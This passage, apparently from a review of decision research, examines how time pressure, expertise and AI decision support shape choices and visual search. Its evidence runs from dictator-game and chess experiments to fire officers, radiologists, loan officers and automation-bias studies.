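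The full model also adds random noise, so a lower threshold produces some errors unrelated to gaze. Oddly, in the simple version, the first look at left subtracts 1.8 for an option the person hasn't seen yet. If unseen options counted for nothing, that look would add the full 5, and looking first at an option would help it even more.

### Time pressure and generosity

Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, used a model of this kind to explain why time pressure makes some people more generous and others more selfish. In their first study, 60 people each made 160 choices in the kind of dictator game that Teoh and Hutcherson later used. A proposal that gave one player more than the $50 default always gave the other less. A choice counted as generous if the participant gave up money so that the partner got more. People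 had 1.5 seconds for half of the choices and 10 seconds for the rest. One randomly selected choice determined the real payments, at a fifth of the stated amounts.

With the shorter limit, people took 0.86 seconds on average instead of 3.71, and 36.5% of their choices were generous instead of 41.1%. The drop in generosity was statistically significant but did not replicate in two further samples of 65 and 49 people. These results count against theories that everyone's first impulse is selfish and theories that everyone's is generous.

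A difference between individuals did replicate. People who were especially selfish under the shorter limit became less selfish with more time, and people who were especially generous became less generous (r = −.31). Generosity with 10 seconds did not predict the change (r = −.10), and Teoh and colleagues report a separate analysis that rules out the possibility that extreme scores simply became more ordinary by chance.

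The researchers also tracked the eyes of 57 of the participants. Under the shorter limit, people looked more at their own payoff for about the first 0.3 seconds. With 10 seconds, this early bias was significantly weaker and could have been chance. Each person's own payoff always appeared on the same side, so people could plan to look there, even though 0.3 seconds is hardly long enough to read an amount and react to it. The early bias also varied more between people under the shorter limit.

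People who looked more at their own payoff early on were less generous, especially under the shorter limit. Early gaze accounted for about 11% of the variation in generosity, but its extra influence under time pressure accounted for only about 1%.

### Comparing the possible mechanisms

Teoh and colleagues then fitted an accumulation model to the choices and decision times of 50 people. The model gives weights to the person's own payoff, the partner's payoff and the inequality between them. An amount counts for less while the person is looking elsewhere, and for nothing until they have looked at it once. (The paper defines θ as the share of influence an unattended amount loses, so 0.7 there corresponds to 0.3 in the example above.)

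Teoh and colleagues considered three ways a deadline could change generosity. Hurried people might weigh the payoffs differently, which the researchers take to be the dual-process prediction. They might look at the payoffs differently. Or they might start each choice leaning toward a generous or selfish answer, a bias that would matter more when they gather less evidence.

To test the role of gaze, the researchers fitted the model to half of each person's choices and used it to predict the other half. It predicted fairly well how much each person's generosity changed under time pressure (r = .48). A model with a starting bias but no gaze did worse (r = .22, not significant). The gaze model predicted these changes just as well without the bias toward generosity or selfishness (r = .50).

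This favors gaze over a starting bias, but the comparison may not have been fair. The gaze model seems to have used eye movements recorded in the same trials it was predicting, which the starting-bias model did not have. Some of the gaze model's advantage could come from people looking at whatever supports a choice they are already forming.

The evidence against a change in weights is weaker. The deadline greatly lowered people's thresholds, but it also increased the weight they gave to their own payoff and to inequality. Teoh and colleagues discount the changes in weight because they did not predict whose generosity changed. That conclusion comes from data on only 50 people, analyzed with a stepwise regression, which adds and drops predictors automatically. The regression kept an interaction between early gaze, its change under time pressure and concern for the partner, but follow-up tests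 of that interaction fell just short of statistical significance.

### Steering the first look

In a second study, the researchers controlled what people saw first. Two hundred people played a similar game online and clicked to reveal the two amounts one at a time. On about a third of the trials, they chose which amount to open first. On the others, the program made them start with their own amount or their partner's. They had to either answer within three seconds or wait three seconds and then answer within ten.

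Under the shorter limit, people were more generous when they had to open their partner's amount first than when they had to open their own first. The published coefficient implies that their odds of choosing generously were about 2.3 times as high, assuming that the analysis coded the two orders as 0 and 1. With more time, the order had no reliable effect. When people picked the order themselves under the shorter limit, the odds were about 2.8 times as high if they opened their partner's amount first. Most of the link between the first look and a hurried choice therefore seems to come from the look itself, and less from generous people being more curious about their partner's amount.

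This is good evidence that early information can cause a hurried choice, although the study controlled clicks, not eye movements, and the researchers excluded nearly as many people (196) as they kept. The result fits the accumulation model, which predicts that the first look matters most when the threshold is low. But it could also fit a dual-process account, since a fast process that reacts to whatever arrives first would have the same effect.

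The first study is also a problem for the simplest accumulation account. Hurried people looked in different places from the start, both in this study and in the Toronto framing experiment. If a deadline only lowered the threshold, they would have begun their search as usual and ended it sooner. Teoh and colleagues suspect that people deliberately look first at what they care about most, but the researchers can't rule out an automatic habit, because each person's own payoff always appeared in the same place.

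### Adjusting a first guess

Fumarola and colleagues offer another account in which one process stops early, and they apply it to risk. In their theory, people start with a guess about what a gamble is worth, called an anchor, and adjust it as they consider more information. When the alternative is a sure amount, that amount becomes the anchor. For each possible outcome of the gamble:

estimate = anchor + c × (outcome − anchor)

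The factor c is small for outcomes near the anchor and close to 1 for distant ones, because people partly believe the anchor is exactly right and dismiss small departures from it.

Suppose a person can take $9 for sure or a 90% chance of $10. With plausible settings, c is about .14 for winning $10, which is only a dollar from the $9 anchor, and .99 for winning nothing. The gamble then feels worth 9 + .9 × .14 × 1 − .1 × .99 × 9, or about $8.20, so the person takes the sure $9. If the amounts are losses, the gamble feels like losing $8.20, so the person prefers it to a sure loss of $9. These preferences reverse for unlikely outcomes. A 10% chance of $10 feels worth about $1.80, so the person prefers it to a sure $1. Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes.

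In simulations, each further adjustment made the estimates less variable. With the updating rule that Fumarola and colleagues prefer, further adjustments also reduced the bias quickly, so someone who stops early would show a stronger fourfold pattern even without a second system of thought. With a different updating rule, the bias lasted for many steps.

The researchers wanted to explain an experiment by Kirchler and colleagues in which time pressure made people more cautious about gains and more willing to gamble on losses. They collected no new data. Since Belli and colleagues' meta-analysis found a different average pattern, the theory may explain an effect that occurs only in some tasks.

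### How quickly people can weigh many cues

The idea that hurried people need simpler rules rests on the assumption that weighing many pieces of information takes a long time. Glöckner and Betsch (2008) challenged that assumption in *Multiple-Reason Decision Making Based on Automatic Processing*. They suspected that people in earlier experiments had used non-compensatory rules under time pressure because Mouselab slowed their search, not because they couldn't weigh the information fast enough.

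Three experiments tested this. In the first, people could see all the information at once. In the second, they used the standard Mouselab program under different time limits. The third used more complex tasks to rule out other explanations, such as more elaborate heuristics. The results indicated that people can make weighted additive choices quickly when the display does not restrict their search. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* gives the time as about 1.5 seconds.

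In a companion paper, *Modeling option and strategy choices with connectionist networks*, Glöckner and Betsch (2008) describe similar results when people judged which of two cities was larger. People saw three or six cues, such as whether each city had a university, and had to answer as quickly as possible. Most people's choices fitted a weighted compensatory rule. Even with six cues, the median decision took less than three seconds. At normal speeds, that is enough time to look at most of the twelve cells, six for each city, but not to do much arithmetic.

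The later study *Fast and effective* (Brusovansky et al., 2018) classified 59% of participants as users of the weighted additive rule and 29% as users of take-the-best, a form of the lexicographic rule. The first group was more accurate and no slower. The Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting?*, which explains the study, notes that participants chose under time pressure, which makes the mental arithmetic behind a weighted additive rule difficult. People probably reached similar answers without doing the arithmetic.

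Glöckner and Betsch explain how this could work with a model called parallel constraint satisfaction. It is a network with one node for each cue and each option. A cue that favors an option has a positive link to it, a cue that counts against it has a negative link, and the options inhibit each other. Every node updates its activation at the same time:

new activation = .95 × old activation + input × (1 − old activation), if the input is positive

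new activation = .95 × old activation + input × (old activation + 1), if the input is negative

A node's input is the sum of the activations of all connected nodes, each multiplied by the strength of its link. For example, a node with an activation of .5 rises to .575 if its input is .2 and falls to .175 if its input is −.2. Activation also flows back from the options to the cues, which strengthens the cues that favor the leading option and weakens the others. When the network settles, the person chooses the most active option.

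This model predicts that decisions take longer when the cues conflict, even if the amount of information stays the same. An extra cue that agrees with the others can make a decision faster, as Glöckner and Betsch later observed. A person who works through the cues one by one, however, should take longer with each extra cue they read.

### One model for quick and careful choices

*Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* (Forst and Glöckner, 2026) tested whether the network model works equally well for both kinds of decision. In an online study, 128 people chose between two stocks in 60 different problems, each with predictions from four experts. The display showed all the predictions and how often each expert had been right. The researchers told 67 people to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and 61 to take their time and reflect,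 but set no fixed deadline for either group.

| | Intuitive | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Average decision time (seconds) | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| Choices matching the statistically best answer | 87% | 91% |
| Participants best described by the network model | 63% | 54% |
| Participants best described by the weighted additive rule | 24% | 33% |
| Participants best described by a simpler heuristic | 13% | 13% |

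The differences in strategy were not statistically significant, and the network model predicted choices, decision times and confidence at least as well in the deliberate group as in the intuitive group. Forst and Glöckner conclude that one process can account for both kinds of decision, but say that their results do not rule out separate processes. The share of people who fitted the weighted additive rule was nine points higher in the deliberate group, and a study this size could easily miss a real difference that small. The intuitive group also took more than five seconds per choice, which leaves time for some deliberation.

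A higher threshold could explain why the deliberate group was slower and more accurate. But Forst and Glöckner think the network model explains the wider evidence more directly, because people change how they interpret information while deciding. In a study that Glöckner and Betsch describe, people rated how well cues predict a city's size, thought about how they would judge one pair of cities, and then rated the cues again. Their ratings shifted, whereas in a simple accumulation model people add up evidence without changing what each piece is worth.

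### When people have to search for the information

Some experiments support strategy selection by showing that people do change rules under time pressure. Rieskamp and Hoffrage (2008) found that people relied more on non-compensatory strategies when time was short, in line with the work of Payne and colleagues. Although people can weigh six cues in three seconds, they may not do so in every task.

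Söllner, Bröder and Hilbig (2013), in *Deliberation versus automaticity in decision making*, looked for the conditions under which people decide automatically rather than deliberately. They asked everyone to judge which of two fictitious cities was larger from four cues, but varied the display. Some people saw a table of plus and minus signs. Others saw a simplified map of each city, with a letter for each cue that was present. A harder version of the map also contained 10 to 14 irrelevant letters.

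People's choices, decision times and confidence fitted the network model more often with the table than with the map. Step-by-step strategies became more common when the display required more searching. A third experiment varied the amount of searching within the table format and confirmed that the searching, not the map itself, made the difference.

These results can reconcile much of the evidence. People may combine information quickly once they can see it, but still need a plan for finding it. Glöckner and Betsch similarly propose that deliberate processes control the search and an automatic process combines the information found. In a snack display or a long text, most of the time goes into searching, so a deadline could change people's search plans without changing how they weigh information.

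Söllner and colleagues also argue that a single model still leaves open the question of how people choose a strategy, because the model needs different parameter values for different situations and something has to set them. The same applies to the threshold in an accumulation model. A person who lowers it because of a deadline trades accuracy for speed, as does a person who picks an easier rule in strategy selection.

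The two accounts can describe the same behavior. In the film table, suppose someone compares films A and C one attribute at a time, starting with the most important. A leads by .8 after the star, by .1 after the budget and the rating, and trails by .4 after the screenplay. With a threshold of .8, the person stops at the star and picks A, as the lexicographic rule requires. If the threshold is 1, the person goes through all four attributes without reaching it and picks C, as the weighted additive rule requires.

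### The case for two kinds of processing

Defenders of dual-process accounts can reply that critics often attack too simple a version. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019) adopts Evans and Stanovich's definition, in which Type 1 processes are rapid and automatic and supply a default response. Type 2 processes can override that response, and they depend on working memory and hypothetical thinking. The two types typically differ in speed and effort, but those differences do not define them. A deadline should therefore make Type 1 responses more common, though a fast answer is not necessarily intuitive. On this view, evidence that people can weigh six cues quickly does not count against dual-process accounts, because an automatic process can be sophisticated.

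Newer theories, known as dual-process 2.0, also drop the assumption that logical answers arrive late. A person may have a heuristic intuition and a logical intuition at the same time. If these conflict, deliberation can override the heuristic answer in favor of the logical one, but never the reverse. Researchers can test this prediction about the direction in which people change their minds.

Perhaps the best argument for two types of processing comes from experiments that burden working memory instead of limiting time. In studies that Capraro reviews, people who had to do a memory task while deciding relied more on stereotypes, showed less self-control when choosing between cake and fruit salad, and cared less about future rewards. A lower threshold does not obviously explain these effects, so an accumulation theorist would have to add that the memory task makes the evidence noisier or draws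 attention away from some of it.

This evidence is also limited, because the memory task may interfere with the particular decision in ways unrelated to intuition, and some people fail the task. Forst and Glöckner add that dual-process theories have not specified well enough how people notice and resolve conflicts between answers. Without those details, it is hard to say which results would count against the theories.

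### Why deadlines are a weak test of intuition

Even if people have a separate intuitive process, a deadline may not reveal it. Capraro describes three problems with experiments on social decisions. The first is that people can think about their decision before the clock starts, because researchers have to let them read the instructions at their own pace or some will misunderstand the task. In experiments with many similar trials, people can also settle on a policy early and apply it quickly afterward.

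Many studies also set long limits of 5 to 10 seconds, partly because people need time to read the decision screen. The Toronto experiments on framing and generosity used limits of 1 and 1.5 seconds. These shorter limits leave less time to deliberate but also less time to look at the options, so a change in choices could come from missing information.

The third problem is that experimenters can make people wait but can't make them answer in time. Excluding people who miss the deadline can make time pressure seem to change choices when it doesn't. Suppose that, of 100 people, 60 decide quickly and half of them are generous, while 40 decide slowly and 30% of them are generous. Without a deadline, 42% are generous. If all the slow people miss the deadline and the researchers exclude them, the figure rises to 50%, although the deadline didn't change anyone's choice. Keeping late answers avoids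 this bias but includes choices that people made without the intended pressure.

Researchers have tried to reduce missed trials in several ways, such as letting people practice answering quickly or deducting money for every second they take. In Teoh and colleagues' first study, people missed only 4.7% of the trials with the 1.5-second limit. Teoh and colleagues left these trials out when they compared choices, but included them when they fitted the model by estimating how often the model would fail to reach a decision in time.

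The comparison condition can also make results harder to interpret. Some experiments compare a deadline with unlimited time, and others compare it with a forced delay. In the second study by Teoh and colleagues, people in the slower condition could not answer for the first three seconds, so a difference between the conditions could come from the delay as well as the deadline.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

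Many common findings fit all three accounts. Hurried people decide faster, make fewer fixations, see less of the information and are often less accurate. A dual-process theorist can attribute this to missing deliberation, a strategy theorist to a simpler rule, and an accumulation theorist to a lower threshold. A larger framing effect or a change in average generosity doesn't distinguish the accounts either, because each can explain both results with suitable assumptions about people's intuitions, their rules or where they look first.

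The beginning of the search is more informative. The early gaze shifts in Toronto are evidence that people under time pressure do more than stop sooner, at least when they can anticipate where information will appear or recognize it from the corner of their eye. To test whether people plan these looks, Teoh and colleagues suggest moving the two payoffs predictably between trials. People who plan could follow the change, while people who look at one place out of habit would look at the wrong amount.

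A surprise deadline would help distinguish an early stop from a change of rule. Researchers could tell one group that they have two seconds and interrupt another group after two seconds without warning. People can't switch to a quicker rule for a deadline they don't expect. If they used such a rule only when warned, the two groups should search differently and make different errors. If both groups searched the same way and picked whichever option was ahead when time ran out, an early stop would be enough to explain the choices.

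The two explanations also predict different errors. A lower threshold should cause errors mostly between options of similar value, and these errors should favor whatever the person saw first. The lexicographic rule should cause errors even when one option is much better overall, as long as the other is better on the most important attribute. Under that rule, making people look first at an unimportant attribute should have little effect if they still have time to check the most important one.

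To test dual-process 2.0, researchers could ask for a quick answer and then let people reconsider with the same information in view. The theory rules out changes from a logical answer to a heuristic one. In an accumulation model, noise can favor the correct answer early and the wrong one later, so some people should change from right to wrong. The test requires problems with a clear logical answer, so choices about generosity or taste would not work.

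## Pattern recognition in experienced decision-makers

Most of the experiments so far tested students, often on tasks they had never done. People who examine X-rays, loan applications or machine output for a living have usually seen many similar cases, so they may decide quickly because they recognize a case, without choosing a simpler rule or cutting an analysis short.

### Recognizing a situation instead of comparing options

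In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years of experience, who direct crews and equipment at fires. Each officer described a challenging incident from beginning to end, and the interviewers then went back over it to find the points where the officer could have acted differently. They found 156 such decision points in 32 incidents. The officers estimated that they made 78% of these decisions in less than a minute.

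The officers rarely felt that they were choosing, though the researchers had expected to hear about difficult choices. At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officers recognized the situation as typical and knew what to do without considering an alternative. They compared options at fewer than 12% of the points.

Klein and colleagues call this a recognition-primed decision. The officer matches the scene to a familiar type, which brings to mind a usual response and an expectation of what should happen next. If the match is doubtful, the officer imagines carrying out the response and looks for problems. If there are any, the officer changes the plan or considers the next most typical response.

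One officer had to rescue a semiconscious woman who was hanging face down from the supports of a highway sign. He first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front, and he realized turning her over would be dangerous. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can be fastened from behind. This took less than a minute, and he never compared two pieces of equipment with each other. The belt turned out to be too big, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realized only afterward that he could have secured her with a rope.

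A lexicographic rule is also fast, but it needs at least two options and an attribute to compare them on. An officer who recognizes a fire needs only one option, and most of the skill is in reading the scene, so Klein and colleagues conclude that the lexicographic rule does not fit most of their cases. Recognition is closer to satisficing, since the officer accepts the first option that seems workable. But unlike the students in the snack experiment, an experienced officer tends to think of a good option first.

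The evidence has several weaknesses. People may not remember, or even notice, a comparison that took a second. The interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves, and they didn't formally check whether different people would classify the decisions the same way. They also didn't study whether the decisions were correct.

One of the fires, at an oil pumping station, burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with. Officers compared options at 8 of the 22 decision points there, but at only 10 of the 134 in the other incidents. Unfamiliarity may explain the difference, but the officers at the pumping station also had more time and often decided in groups.

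### How chess experts look at a board

Chess allows researchers to test whether familiarity matters, because they can scramble a position without changing its pieces. Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001), in *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, showed 8 experts, 8 intermediate players and 16 novices a board that alternated between two versions, and asked them to find the one piece that differed. In part of the experiment, the researchers hid every piece outside a circle around the point where the player was looking. They adjusted the circle to find the smallest size that did not slow the player down.

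Chess experts took in a much larger area of the board than the other players when the positions came from real games. When the pieces were shuffled, the groups did not differ. The experts' advantage therefore came from knowing chess positions, not from generally better perception or memory.

In a second experiment, 40 other players judged whether a king was in check on a board of nine squares. They began each trial by looking at the center square, which was always empty.

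| Average | Experts | Intermediate players | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time (milliseconds) | 861 | 1,087 | 1,207 |
| Errors | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Trials without any eye movement | 15.9% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Fixation duration, other trials (milliseconds) | 274 | 269 | 281 |

Experts sometimes answered without looking directly at any piece. When they did move their eyes, they made fewer fixations, and more of them fell between pieces. By the usual measures, the experts would seem to have taken in the least information, but they made the fewest errors.

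Experts' skill at recognizing chess patterns depends partly on what the pieces look like. Reingold and Sheridan (2023), in *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing*, asked 18 experts and 24 novices to find the one board out of six on which two pieces were attacking the king. Players could see only the board they were looking at. With the usual chess symbols, experts took 3.6 seconds and novices took 4.9. When letters replaced the symbols, experts took 4.8 seconds and novices took 5.5, so the experts' lead shrank even though the problems were the same.

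When the boards used familiar symbols instead of letters, the experts' first fixation on each board was longer, and they more often needed only that one. A long fixation can therefore reflect fast recognition, which is another reason not to treat it as evidence of deliberation.

About an hour of practice may change where people look. Orquin, Bagger and Mueller Loose (2013), in *Learning affects top down and bottom up modulation of eye movements*, had 68 people make 48 choices among yogurts. As the session went on, people looked more at the information that mattered to them, and the layout influenced their gaze less. The researchers note that people who make repeated choices commonly become faster and more accurate while using less information. Switching between the decision rules that Payne and colleagues simulated would not readily produce this pattern, because the quicker rules tend to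 be less accurate. Looking at less information may therefore be a sign of learning what to skip as well as of hurrying.

### What radiologists see in half a second

Radiologists can sometimes tell that a mammogram (a breast X-ray) is abnormal before they have had time to search it. *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) tested 23 radiologists on a brief glimpse of each image. Some images came from women whose mammograms had been reported as normal but who were later diagnosed with cancer. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) compared half-second viewing with unlimited viewing. Radiologists did better than chance, but the signal was weak, and more time made no consistent difference.

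*Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* describes two explanations for this impression. Radiologists may notice something in a particular place, which then guides their eyes, or they may react to the texture of the whole breast. The second explanation would account for why they do better than chance even when they see only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one. An impression based on overall texture could lead a radiologist to search more carefully, but it wouldn't indicate where to look.

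A radiologist's first impression of a mammogram is too unreliable to replace a search. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists gave their impressions of the same mammograms on two occasions, seeing each image for half a second. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, only 13 of them scored at least .6 for agreement between their own two sets of answers, and agreement between radiologists was .31.

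In ordinary viewing, experts tend to look at an abnormality in a mammogram or CT scan within half a second to two seconds, according to the review *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*. But they spend 4 to 45 seconds on an image, depending on the task. This suggests that quick recognition is usually the start of an examination rather than the whole of it.

### Professionals with more or less time

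Few experiments seem to have tracked the gaze of professionals while varying the time they had. Aviation studies more often compare people with different levels of skill. In *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance* (Brams, Hooge and colleagues, 2018), 24 pilots and 26 non-pilots watched cockpit videos and looked for faulty instruments. The pilots found more of the faults. They spent less time on each visit to an instrument and more time looking at the areas between instruments, much as chess experts look between pieces. *Eye tracking in Educational Science* describes a study of 31 air traffic controllers in which the more skilled ones also looked mainly at the aircraft and the space between them.

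Other studies vary the difficulty of a flight. *Investigating the role of flight phase and task difficulty* describes one in which 18 pilots with little experience landed a simulated plane. In high winds, they looked at the runway longer and monitored their instruments less. This resembles filtering, but making a task harder is not the same as shortening its deadline.

The most useful experiment for this question is by Bertram, Helle and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Expertise on Eye Movement Behaviour in Medical Image Perception*. They showed abdominal CT scans as videos of about 600 images to 7 radiologists, 9 radiographers, who check image quality but don't make diagnoses, and 22 psychology students. Everyone looked for enlarged lymph nodes and for other, more obvious abnormalities. These are the percentages of correct answers about the lymph nodes:

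| Images per second | Approximate length | Radiologists | Radiographers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 86 seconds | 81% | 61% | 53% |
| 14 | 43 seconds | 86% | 51% | 44% |
| 28 | 21 seconds | 86% | 48% | 53% |

Radiologists did no worse at four times the speed, although most found the fastest videos too fast. But the evidence is thin. Each radiologist saw only three videos at each speed, so the difference between 81% and 86% is a single answer. The fastest videos always came last, so practice could have made up for the lost time. People could also take as long as they liked to answer after a video ended.

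The radiologists' eye movements depended on the abnormality present. When enlarged nodes appeared in two of the scans, the share of their fixations on the area where nodes are usually found rose from 30% to 54%. The other groups showed no such increase. When a swollen urinary tract, a much more obvious abnormality, appeared, the radiologists hardly looked at it more than before, but all seven reported it.

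The seven participants did worse on a scan whose largest enlarged node was in an unusual part of the abdomen. Only three (43%) noticed that the scan contained enlarged nodes, compared with 86% for the other two scans that had them. Smaller enlarged nodes appeared in the usual area on this scan, but for no more than about three seconds.

Guo and Wang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure on decision-making and visual search characteristics*, tested an actual deadline, though with college athletes rather than professionals. They showed basketball clips to 20 highly ranked players and 20 novices, who had either one second or unlimited time to decide whether the player with the ball should pass, drive or shoot. With the deadline, both groups made fewer fixations and became less accurate, but the skilled players' accuracy fell less. The abstract is more favorable than these results, describing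 the skilled players' accuracy as holding up and their eye movements as stable.

### Loan officers who use most of the information

Experienced people don't always rely on shortcuts. In *Loan officers’ decision strategies*, Boksem, Fattobene and colleagues tested 42 loan officers at a large Dutch bank who had been in the job for 9 years on average. The officers made 30 choices, without a deadline, between pairs of companies described by twelve attributes, such as debt and market leadership. The researchers used a senior officer's weights to pick problems for which a lexicographic rule (take-the-best) and a weighted additive rule would favor different companies. They then fitted three rules to each officer's choices, using the officer's own ratings of the attributes.

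The weighted additive rule fitted 62% of the officers best, a version with equal weights fitted 21% best, and take-the-best fitted only 14% best. For about half of the officers, the evidence did not clearly favor the best-fitting rule over the next best, but it was usually clear whether the rule was compensatory.

Their eye movements are consistent with this result. On average, the officers looked at both companies' values on 10.6 of the 12 attributes. Even those who fitted take-the-best did so for 9.3, although the rule should have required only about one to three. They mostly searched in the order shown on the screen, not in order of importance. Search order alone would not have revealed the difference between the groups.

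Earlier studies had found that take-the-best was the most common strategy among experienced burglars, police officers and airport customs officers. Boksem and colleagues suggest that lending is different because loan officers decide more slowly, have to justify their decisions and don't get quick, clear feedback. The task may also have affected the result, because it reduced each company to labels such as "conservative" and "aggressive", which may have removed the patterns that officers recognize in real applications. Because nobody had a deadline, the study can't show what loan officers do when rushed.

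### Why longer thinking goes with worse chess moves

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, analyzed 80,359 moves from 1,592 professional chess games. All the players were rated at least 2,500, the level required to become a grandmaster. The researchers left out each player's first fifteen moves, which players often memorize, and used a chess program much stronger than any human to find the best move in each position.

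Each additional minute a player spent on a move was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of playing the best one. Harder positions explain part of this, since players spend longer on them. The difference shrank to 1.6 points per minute when the researchers controlled for how many continuations the program had to examine, how far the best move was ahead of the second best, and how much time the player had left.

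This doesn't mean that players would do better if they hurried, because they decide for themselves when to stop thinking. They can play a strong move as soon as they recognize it, but they keep looking if they see nothing convincing. The program's measures can't fully account for how hard a position is for a particular player.

Suppose a player recognizes a promising move in 60 of 100 positions, plays it within a minute and is right 90% of the time. In the other 40, the player would be right 30% of the time after one minute but thinks for ten and is right 50% of the time. The slow moves are right less often than the fast ones, even though the extra thinking helped. With a one-minute limit on every move, the player would find the best move in 66 positions instead of 74.

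Among moves that took equally long, players were also more likely to find the best one when they had more time left on the clock, by about 0.6 points for every ten minutes. Sunde and colleagues suggest that more time in reserve may reduce stress or mental load. They also cite earlier studies in which extra thinking time improved play.

### When fast recognition is reliable

People can learn useful patterns when the same signs regularly go with the same outcomes and they soon find out whether they were right. Firefighting often meets both conditions. One officer in the interviews by Klein and colleagues expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if his crew's water was reaching the source of the fire. When it didn't, he quickly learned that the fire was somewhere else. A loan officer may not find out for years that a loan was a mistake. The officers in the Dutch study all worked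 for the same bank, but they didn't unanimously rate any attribute as either more or less important than average. They may have had too little feedback to learn the same lessons.

Recognition can fail even among experts with plenty of practice and feedback. In *The mechanisms and boundary conditions of the Einstellung effect in chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) studied chess problems in which a familiar solution can keep players from finding a better one. Reingold and Sheridan describe an earlier experiment in which experts who were told to judge only one of two attacking pieces had trouble ignoring the other when it was giving check.

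Recognition can also help people sense that something is wrong. One fire officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire, but it had little effect. The house was also getting very hot and strangely quiet. Without knowing why, he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he reacted to a mismatch between the familiar pattern of a fire and the heat, quiet and weak effect of the water in this one.

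Experienced reviewers who rely on noticing what looks unusual may miss a machine error that looks like a normal case. Suppose a program summarizes a loan application and gets the company's debt wrong, but the figure is typical for a company of that size. An experienced officer in a hurry may see an ordinary application and approve it. To catch the error, the officer would have to compare the summary with the original accounts, and a deadline may not leave time for that. If the loan is repaid anyway, the officer may never learn about the mistake.

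This is an inference, since none of these studies asked people to find machine errors. Research on radiologists who use machine advice tests it more directly. Experience should help more with errors that look odd, such as a debt larger than any the officer has seen, than with errors that look ordinary. A test would need both kinds, with the same time limit and equally serious consequences.

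## Where people look when they check a machine's output

Unless a wrong debt figure in a program's loan summary is obviously odd, an officer can catch it only by looking at the company's accounts, noticing that they contradict the summary, and trusting the accounts over the program.

chance of catching the error = chance of looking × chance of noticing after looking × chance of overriding the machine after noticing

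In an invented example where the three chances are .9, .8 and .9, the officer catches .9 × .8 × .9, or 65%, of the errors. If a deadline cuts the first chance to .5 and changes nothing else, the officer catches 36%. Even someone who never failed at the other two steps would then catch only half. If the deadline also shortens each look, so that the chance of noticing falls to .6, the officer catches 27%.

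The first two steps are the same as in a search without software. The third arises because the machine has already given an answer and the reviewer has to disagree with it.

### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a loan officer approves a bad loan because the program gave no warning. It can also lead to a commission error, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when a loan officer turns down a sound company because of a false warning.

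In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students near the end of their degree to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one drug unsafe for that patient. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time, and the researchers told them that the prescribing system's alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. The system gave no alerts for three patients, correct alerts for another three, and for the last three it flagged a safe drug but not the unsafe one.

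| Share of cases | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe drug | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out a safe drug | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The students did worse with incorrect alerts than with no alerts, although the drug reference would have exposed both mistakes. Trust in the system may not explain all of the omission errors. Every patient with a missing alert also had a false one, so some students may have thought they had found the problem and stopped looking. Lyell and colleagues did not track eye movements, and error rates alone can't show which step failed.

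### Looking at less of the image

Several recent eye-tracking studies of people using AI are about breast cancer screening. In one, 12 Dutch radiologists examined 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 2025; later described in Gommers, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, 2026). The radiologists worked first without AI and then, at least 52 days later, with a program that showed a risk category for each examination. They could click a button to see marks on the spots the program rated as suspicious.

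With AI, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area, compared with 11.1% without it. Both figures are low partly because each examination filled a large monitor with four images. The radiologists looked at areas with cancer for 5.4 seconds with AI and 4.4 seconds without it. They did most of their searching before they turned on the AI's marks, covering 7.5% of the breast area beforehand and 4.7% afterward. This may be why AI did not bring their eyes to the cancer any sooner.

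They also divided their time differently among examinations. Their average time per examination stayed at about 30 seconds, but they spent 20 seconds instead of 25 on those in the lowest risk category and 47 instead of 37 on those in the second highest.

This more selective search went with higher accuracy, which Gommers measured as the chance that a radiologist would rate a random mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without. Accuracy rose from .93 to .97, while the program alone scored .99. Searching less of the image did little harm here because the program was rarely wrong. The program put none of the 75 cancers in the lowest risk category, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a program rates a cancer as low risk.

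The closest cases were four cancers that the program rated as intermediate risk. The radiologists recalled these women for further tests in 22 of 48 readings without AI and 19 of 48 with it. Eight of the twelve radiologists recalled one of the women without AI, but four did with it. These numbers are too small to establish an effect, but they fit Gommers's warning that radiologists who look at less of the image could miss cancers that the software does not detect.

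In 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe reported the same narrowing with older software. People covered less of an image when a program marked suspicious spots. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a 2026 pilot study of chest X-rays, found the opposite when boxes around suspicious spots were visible from the start. Radiologists covered more of the lungs and took more time overall, although they found the abnormality sooner and looked at it longer. How and when software displays its marks may therefore matter as much as whether it displays them.

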